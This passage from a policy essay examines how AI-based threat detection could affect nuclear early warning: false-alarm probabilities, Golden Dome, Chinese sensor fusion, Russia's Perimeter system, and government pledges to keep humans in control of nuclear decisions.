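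These attacks suggest that radars are routine targets in a conventional war, so a strike on one is fairly weak evidence that the enemy is planning a nuclear attack. Suppose a war between two nuclear powers has raised the probability of a nuclear attack to 1 in 1,000, and the enemy is twice as likely to hit a certain radar if it is planning a nuclear attack as if it is not. A strike on that radar then raises the probability only to about 1 in 500.

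The greater danger comes with the next false alarm, when a destroyed radar cannot help rule out an attack. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the satellite network in the earlier examples implies a 91 per cent probability of attack. If a working radar that should be able to see the warheads detects nothing, the probability falls to 9 per cent. If the enemy has destroyed the radar, the probability stays at 91 per cent. Evidence is most needed on how a government would interpret a strike on its sensors by another nuclear power, but no such strike is on record.

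### Acting before the launch

Some planners want to stop missiles before anyone fires them. The American military calls this "left of launch", because it comes to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. A later review by the first Trump administration added attacks on launchers to the country's missile defence posture. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

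Predicting a launch relies on the least complete data, because an unfired missile produces no plume or radar echo. Analysts have to infer from evidence such as vehicle movements and radio traffic whether an enemy leader will decide to launch, even though the leader may not have decided yet. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on which signs reliably precede a nuclear first strike. Machine learning can flag unusual behaviour, but it has no examples of preparations for such a strike to learn from. A country preparing to attack may also look just like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears.

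If a country destroys a missile launcher in response to a predicted launch, nobody can know whether the launch would have happened. Developers therefore cannot check the predictions that matter most, which are the ones countries act on.

Rhombus Power, which sells prediction software to the US Air Force, reports that 25,000 of its roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78 per cent. The score means little unless we know what the software was predicting and how hard it was to predict. If a hypothetical program correctly identified 78 per cent of coming nuclear launches and 78 per cent of cases of ordinary activity, its likelihood ratio would be about 3.5, compared with 9,900 for the satellite network. If the prior probability of a launch was 1 in 100,000, a positive prediction would raise that probability to about 1 in 28,000, far too low to justify an attack on a nuclear power.

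Such software could also calm a crisis. According to The New Republic, the company says it helped calm a standoff between India and Pakistan. Its software had picked out activity at Pakistan's bases that might have looked like preparation for a nuclear strike, though only the company's officials vouch for this. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising. A state that expects to lose its missiles before it can fire them has a reason to fire early.

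### The case for better warning

Several of these paths to escalation begin with bad or missing information, so better information should make them less likely. Horowitz and colleagues present this argument and its risks.

More capable software could combine more data than a crew can read and recognise false signs as well as real threats, which would reduce false alarms. It could do so faster, which would leave leaders more of their few minutes. Automation further down the chain saves time too. Both Russia and the United States could reportedly retarget all their missiles in about ten seconds, and this probably made their leaders more willing to keep the missiles off enemy targets in peacetime. (The Russian missiles, according to one report, return to their wartime targets if somebody fires them without a flight plan, so the arrangement offers little protection against an accidental launch.)

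Better monitoring could also reassure a government that its rival is not preparing an attack. If surprise attacks become harder, both sides have less reason to strike first. Missed detections would then be less likely to lead to raised alerts, which may be the most valuable benefit for a country with poor sensors. Automation could also make the warning network harder to blind. High-flying drones could replace lost satellite links, and networks could reroute data around damaged parts.

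According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike, was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. If retaliation was certain, they did not need to launch on an ambiguous warning. The officers offered this purpose as the reason Moscow kept the system secret, since it could not deter attackers who did not know about it. By their account, leaders would have switched Perimeter on in a crisis, and its sensors would have looked for the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected them and received no order to halt from the General Staff, it would have waited between 15 minutes and an hour, then passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials say it never entered service.

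Horowitz and colleagues admit that many of these benefits are speculative. They use "automation" mainly to mean systems that follow rules written by people. In 2019 they thought machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. It has improved greatly since then, but data from real attacks are still lacking.

### What happens to the time saved

Critics reply that the leader may never get the extra minutes, because planners could use them to respond faster instead. In the resolution-time formula, a faster response can cancel the whole gain in safety. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has shown that a government would act this way. The incentive is stronger for a state that fears losing its missiles than for one with many submarines.

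Tamburrini argues that people have to check a classifier's output, because any classifier will occasionally be wrong and one mistake could be catastrophic. The check may take up all the time that the software saved. Officers already check every alarm, though, so the software makes matters worse only if its classifications take longer to check than today's reports. That is quite possible with an opaque model. Tamburrini mentions image classifiers that mislabelled school buses as ostriches after tiny changes to the picture. An officer used to looking for the usual kinds of fault would not know how to check for an error like that.

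Saltini describes a scenario set in 2029, during a war over Taiwan. An American warning system based on deep learning has detected every test launch correctly for four years. It then reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles that do not exist. An operator reviews the findings, but there is no time for further checks. The United States launches, and nobody can work out afterwards what went wrong.

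The scenario is fictional and leaves out the second kind of sensor, which would normally be the main obstacle to such a launch. The system in the scenario earned its perfect record by detecting real missiles, so the record is evidence about missed detections but provides almost no evidence about false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues also worry that a good peacetime record will lead people to trust a system too much.

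The number of false alarms that get past officers depends on both how many the system raises and what share the officers catch. Optimists tend to talk about the first, and critics about the second. Suppose an old system raises 100 false alarms a year and officers catch 99 per cent of them, so one gets through. New software raises only ten, but all ten look certain. If officers still catch 99 per cent, one gets through every ten years. If they catch 90 per cent, one gets through every year, as before, and if they catch 80 per cent, two do.

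### Mistaken identity in other people's wars

Great powers often support opposite sides in smaller conflicts, and their forces then operate close together. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a paper from August 2026, consider how such a proxy war could turn into a direct one. Autonomous weapons might misidentify a target and attack a great power's aircraft, ship or advisers. AI could also shorten the time for decisions and fill the crisis with false information. They express the risk as a product:

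risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × (1 − chance that they defuse it)

(They call the result the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one, but it is a rate because it includes the rate of smaller wars.) The last factor matters most for warning errors. If AI reduces the share of crises that governments defuse from 99 in 100 to 98 in 100, the risk doubles.

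Kempkey and colleagues take the counterarguments seriously. Proxies let great powers pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia used them this way in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the conflict escalated most sharply in 2022, when Russia stopped relying on proxies and invaded. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. AI might also improve early warning and crisis management. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that this path is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, perhaps only slightly. They are more confident that the risk would rise than about how much.

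They answer the Cold War objection by arguing that the danger was always high, but that leaders managed it with hours to decide, established lines of communication and some distance from their proxies. This is possible. If there were 40 proxy wars and none led to a superpower war, the chance of escalation in each could still have been as high as 7 per cent. But their evidence for constant danger includes a count of 1,152 "moderately serious" American false alarms between 1977 and 1984. This is almost certainly the number of NORAD's missile display conferences, few of which went any further, and the count does not link any of them to a proxy war.

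Misidentification in a regional war has killed members of a great power's forces. Iraq attacked the USS Stark during the Iran–Iraq War, but the United States did not go to war with Iraq over it. Washington had time to establish that the attack was a mistake. Kempkey and colleagues offer no case that shows whether leaders would still have that time if software were choosing the targets and the responses.

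### What would change each side's mind

The claims rest on very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Best support so far |
|---|---|
| People can reject a false nuclear alarm in time | Cases, all from outside a declared war between nuclear powers |
| A leader would launch on an alarm that passed every check | A model's assumption and role-playing games |
| A missed attack makes a state quicker to fire | One naval case |
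| A state would mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one | Reasoning |
| Automated systems would provoke each other | Reasoning, and one Soviet program with no counterpart |
| The loss of a warning radar would start nuclear escalation | Reasoning, against two cases where it did not |
| Better software will cut false alarms and save time | Reasoning, and tests on simulated or non-nuclear data |
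| Governments will spend the saved time on faster responses | Reasoning and a formula |
| People miss more errors when a machine is usually right | Experiments outside nuclear warning |
| Mistaken identity in a proxy war will draw in great powers | Reasoning, against the Cold War record |

Optimists should change their minds if trials show that officers miss so many of the remaining false alarms that more get through than before. Trainers could test this on a simulator disconnected from live displays by inserting a few errors that look certain among months of correct reports. It would be even stronger evidence against the optimists if a government installed faster software and then shortened its own deadlines. Critics should reconsider if crews kept catching the rare errors and governments wrote a fixed decision time into their procedures before installing the software.

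In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a numerical test borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Analysts would draw an event tree that starts with false threat data. They would estimate the chance that backup systems correct the data, the chance that operators check the original readings, and the chance that both fail and the error ends up in a recommendation to strike. They would then add up the risk of an accidental launch from all such starting points and compare the total with a limit, for example 1 in 10 million a year.

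A credible estimate of the risk should change the critics' minds if it falls below the limit, or the optimists' minds if it falls above. But the limit is about 90,000 times lower than the Barrett model's median estimate for the existing American and Russian systems, and no operating record could confirm that a system meets it. The calculation would depend on the probability that people catch a convincing error, which the two sides already disagree about. Saltini and Pan accept that nobody may be able to calculate the risk with confidence. They think that failure would itself show that a promise to keep humans in the loop is not enough.

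## What governments are building and what they have promised

Governments mostly keep their threat detection software secret, so outsiders, whether optimists or critics, have to infer what it does from calls to contractors, officials' speeches and articles in military journals. Calls to contractors show what a government wants but does not yet have, and speeches show what officials want others to believe. These sources seldom show how well the software works.

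### What the Pentagon wants to buy

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to turn fragmented sensor data into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. The software would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two.

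Those three seconds matter more for shooting a missile down than for deciding whether to retaliate. A glide vehicle turning at 20 m/s² strays 250 metres from its predicted path in five seconds but 40 metres in two, which could matter for an interception. They would make little difference to a president who has several minutes to decide.

The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, or roughly three to four hours of ordinary data at once. A large attack is the kind of event that would cause such a burst, so a fair test would measure the delay during bursts as well as at normal data rates.

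The unit also wants "confidence-scored alerts" that can support three ways of working. In the first, an analyst takes part in each decision. In the second, the software acts while a person supervises and can step in. The third is fully automated and would link the software directly to other machines. How far an automated response to a score of 99 per cent can be trusted depends on the evidence that such scores are right 99 times in 100.

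Companies must show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. Peck gives precise targets for speed but none for accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor target for rare events. If attacks occur on 1 day in 100,000, software that never reports an attack is 99.999% accurate. A useful requirement would set separate limits for false alarms and missed detections.

The unit concedes that existing tools do poorly at separating objects that fly close together, following new threats and keeping their threat models up to date. The admission is believable because published tests of tracking and classification software show similar weaknesses, though a buyer has some reason to exaggerate the faults of what it already owns.

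Other American projects deal more directly with false alarms and gaps in coverage. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, and describes what the software could do "if successful". In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked for low-cost commercial sensors that could track ballistic and hypersonic missiles and tell decoys from real threats. The unit wants to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

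Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and so recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. This would not catch a fault like the bad chip of June 1980, which was between the sensors and the command posts. Software would have to monitor every link from the sensor to the commander's screen to catch both kinds of fault.

### Golden Dome

The largest American project in this field is Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States that would connect satellites, radars and interceptors through one command network. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, calls it "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds to replace isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed,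 according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI.

Very little is public about how well the software works. The first two large tests, one of them in New Mexico in June 2026, were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the military had tried. Guetlein called the tests very promising, but DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) notes that he gave few details, and the Pentagon has not published the design.

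Automation is easier to justify in missile defense than in a decision to retaliate, because an interceptor fired at a false target wastes an expensive weapon, while a nuclear missile fired in error could start a war. Patriot crews also stopped real missiles in 2003 with quick, largely automatic responses.

But some interceptors would have to fire on very little evidence. The Space Force is developing interceptors that would orbit the Earth and hit missiles at several stages of flight, including while their motors are still burning. It plans a first demonstration in 2028. On Blair's timeline, the system would have between 3 and 6 minutes to identify a missile, decide whether to fire, and get an interceptor to it before its motors stop. No ground radar would have detected the missile by then, so the decision would rest mostly on infrared data. If the software mistook a space rocket for a missile,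 the United States could destroy another country's rocket in flight.

The Golden Dome missile shield could also affect nuclear warning through shared data. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing it for operations, describes a network that gives commanders "any sensor, best shooter". If the network also sends its combined tracks to the officers who advise the president, errors that are tolerable in missile defence could affect a nuclear decision. The Pentagon could prevent this by sending those officers the original sensor reports as well.

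Some of the planned automation is much less worrying. Lyons-Burt (2026), in *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome*, reports that an Army general wants fewer people doing jobs such as checking that a system's clock agrees with satellite time. If the clock is off by one second, the system places a warhead 7 km from its true position. Software can check the clock constantly without judging what the object is. A similar check on compass direction might have saved Ukraine International Airlines flight 752.

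Golden Dome may be scaled back before it is built. In September Guetlein said that the first stage, due by 2028, would guard against a "rogue nation" or an attack on the country's leaders, and that the full system would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska. The official cost estimate is $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. By November the programme was relying on money committed from the 2026 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

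### China and the fused verdict

China now has both infrared satellites and large warning radars. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military concluded that China uses them to detect incoming missiles early enough to strike back before the first warhead explodes. China therefore has the equipment to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology), but its officers may not be required to wait for both.

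In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably has no rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. Their main evidence is Chinese research on sensor fusion, including several papers by military authors, some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang. The papers describe software that combines measurements from many sensors into a single answer. Officers who receive only that answer can't tell whether two kinds of sensor agreed. Richter and Tom fear that if missiles appeared to be on the way, officers would rely on a single high-confidence answer instead of checking it.

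The example below shows what a single score can hide. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000. In the first case, the satellites send a very strong report while any warheads are still below the radar's horizon. In the second, the satellites and radar each send a weaker report. The last column allows for a 1 per cent chance that a fault makes the satellites send such a report every day.

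| Evidence | Satellite likelihood ratio | Radar likelihood ratio | Fused probability | Probability allowing for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10 million | 1 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Satellites and radar | 3,200 | 3,200 | 99% | 76% |

A screen that displayed only the fused probability would show 99 per cent both times. Software could correct the score if it were given the true chance of a fault, but nobody knows that figure for a new system. An officer who can see which sensors reported has at least some protection against an uncorrected score.

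Richter and Tom also cite signs that China puts speed first. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. This is almost certainly the research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues rely on, so the two citations should not count as separate evidence. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and says very little about false alarms.

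A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have a system for it. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Others have proposed combining several scans around an object's predicted position before raising an alarm. Some Chinese analysts, like optimists elsewhere, expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

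Richter and Tom say that the secrecy of the Chinese system makes it difficult to reach a confident judgement, and that research on fusion does not prove the absence of a two-sensor rule. They name three signs that would point to one:

- Fused results only advise officers, who still check the separate sensors.
- Separate algorithms assess each kind of sensor.
- Chinese leaders talk more about the risk of false alarms.

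They find few of these signs in Chinese journals.

The study makes a good case that Chinese engineers want fused verdicts, but a weaker one that China lacks a two-sensor rule. Engineers publish their methods in journals, but a government with such a rule might well keep it secret. A Chinese analyst who read the Defense Innovation Unit's call for fused, scored alerts could, on similar grounds, suspect the United States of abandoning its own rule. The evidence would look much the same whether or not China has the rule, so it should change our estimate only slightly.

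### Ninety seconds

Chinese researchers also write about American systems. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on its correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the findings. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could use AI to cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Nobody has confirmed an American plan to do this.

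The claim is hard to reconcile with the physical limits of the sensors. On Blair's timeline, radar confirmation is still at least seven minutes away 90 seconds after a satellite first detects an intercontinental missile. AI could shorten the discussion that follows, but it could not make radar confirmation arrive sooner. A decision within 90 seconds would therefore have to rest on infrared data alone.

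A Chinese belief that the United States will decide in 90 seconds could be dangerous even if it is wrong. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have each deployed around 1,800. Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces find and destroy China's missiles before it can use them. Expecting a 90-second American decision would give Chinese planners another reason to favour fast assessments over a second check. American planners could then point to faster Chinese systems to justify speeding up their own.

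### Russia's satellites and Perimeter

Less is public about Russia. It began launching its current warning satellites in 2015. If Postol is right that they watch particular launch areas and not the whole globe, a missile launched from a submarine elsewhere would first appear on radar. Russian officers would then have only radar data and 7 or 8 minutes to work with. This would help explain why, in a crisis, they can report a missile attack based on radar data alone. Better classification software would not make up for the missing satellite data, because the satellites would not have observed the launch. Public sources do not show whether Russia uses machine learning in its warning system.

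Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike, is better known but poorly documented. Former officials contradicted one another in interviews in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin said that, once switched on in a crisis, the system would launch all the missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said that Soviet leaders had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an arms adviser to the Communist Party, said the system was working by the early 1980s but that leaders had to activate it by hand. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that designers had completed an automatic version but a marshal had turned it down.

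These men may have been describing different versions. Between 1979 and 1986, Soviet crews tested the rockets that would broadcast Perimeter's launch orders, and the system entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it still worked. According to most recent accounts, including that of the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, people in a bunker would make the final decision.

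As the officers described it, Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions, not warnings, so a satellite that mistakes sunlight for missiles could not trigger it. Using several kinds of sensor also guards against false alarms from natural causes. An earthquake could shake the ground and cut the telephone lines to the General Staff, but it would not produce a flash or radiation. In the published descriptions, Perimeter uses fixed rules, which an engineer can test one at a time, rather than a learned model.

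A false alarm could still prompt Russian leaders to switch Perimeter on. Even if they did so to wait rather than launch immediately, a rival that detected the activation might take it for preparation to attack. Russia has not published how often it has activated the system.

### Promises about the decision

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar promises, according to Higgins's *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (2025). India made one at the United Nations in October 2026, where its delegate also said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

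These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do not cover software used to warn leaders of an attack. Suppose a program reports incoming missiles with 99.99 per cent confidence. An officer with no other data confirms the report, and the president orders a launch. If the missiles do not exist, software has caused a nuclear war even though a person made the decision and the government kept its promise. Higgins likewise warns that human control of the final decision may not stop an AI mistake from leading to disaster.

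In the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. This covers early warning, since a warning informs that decision. But a later administration can replace the policy without congressional approval, and an officer who confirms every alarm after a glance would satisfy its wording.

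In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order on the use of nuclear weapons. The policy mainly protects the steps after the president's decision and sets no standard for the evidence that leads to it.

The UN General Assembly made the broadest commitment in December 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. In American usage, "command, control and communications" normally includes the warning network.

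But the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, the countries whose systems matter most, all voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. They rejected its wider wording, which would not have been legally binding. Their votes do not show that they want machines to control nuclear weapons, since three of them have promised human control of the decision to use them. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) concludes that great-power rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve.

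| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, but with no test of how well people check |
| US defence act for 2025 | Mainly the steps that carry out a president's order | Barely |
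| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Probably, but it is not binding |

### Promises to talk

Governments have also agreed to keep discussing the problem. In June 2026, UN members met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). A month earlier, the review conference of the main nuclear non-proliferation treaty had ended without agreement (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). A separate UN draft on AI governance, which a committee approved in November, covers only non-military uses (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

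The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Officials could use it to explain how each country uses AI in early warning, which might correct ideas such as the 90-second decision. Regular meetings would not help during an alarm, when the two countries would need a communication line between people who can find out within minutes whether a missile is real.

On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good,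 but did not explain what they would be.

The declaration promises talks but sets no date, so it is weak evidence that anything will change. Still, the talks would include the three largest nuclear powers, which the Biden–Xi statement did not. Early warning would be a good subject for them, because all three countries lose if one of them believes a false alarm. Restricting warning software would also not require China to discuss the size of its arsenal, which it has consistently refused to do with the other two.

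### Rules that would cover the warning

Governments could promise that officers will always see a separate assessment from each kind of sensor. One algorithm would assess the infrared data and another the radar data, and neither would receive the other's result. Software could still combine the two to improve tracking, but officers would treat the combined score as advice. This would preserve the main benefit of dual phenomenology, which depends on the two sensors' errors being independent.

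A rule that requires separate verdicts from two sensors will miss some real attacks, because some objects are too faint for any single sensor to report and can be found only by fusing the data. The rule also fails when a weapon such as a glide vehicle leaves too little time for the second sensor. Putting the rule in writing would at least force a government to decide before a crisis what to do in that case.

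Higgins proposes using several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad data set does not mislead them all. That would help with errors such as the unrealistic airliner speeds in one published test. But sunlight on a cloud may still fool every algorithm that examines the same satellite image. Higgins also wants leaders to be able to check AI against independent sources, and warning systems to keep working when the AI fails. Both requirements are sound, and the second also lets crews practise without the AI.

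Countries could share launch data too. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to exchange warning data, but they never opened it. Such a centre would be most useful for identifying harmless launches by other countries. If it had existed in 1995, an American officer there could have told the Russians that the rocket from Norway was a research flight.

Shared data would be less convincing if they came from the country suspected of attacking. The United States would report "no launch" if it had launched nothing, but it might report the same if it were attacking. If it would always do so when attacking, the report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and Russia could learn nothing from it. Live data from many sensors would be harder to fake than a statement, and data from a third country with no stake in the crisis would be better still. Sharing also has a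 military drawback, because it reveals what a country's sensors can and cannot detect.

Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear forces off high alert. Doing so would not change the warning software, but it would reduce the harm a wrong assessment could cause. In the Barrett model, the estimated risk falls by nearly half if the United States and Russia both keep their forces at lower alert half the time.

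These proposals differ in how much cooperation they need. Sharing launch data requires at least two willing governments, and a country that lowers its alert may want proof that its rival has done the same. A government can introduce separate sensor verdicts without a treaty or inspections, and they will protect it from its own false alarms whatever its rivals do. Rivals could not see the change inside a secret command centre, but the government could reassure them somewhat by publishing the rule, much as Higgins suggests that nuclear powers publish their policies on AI.
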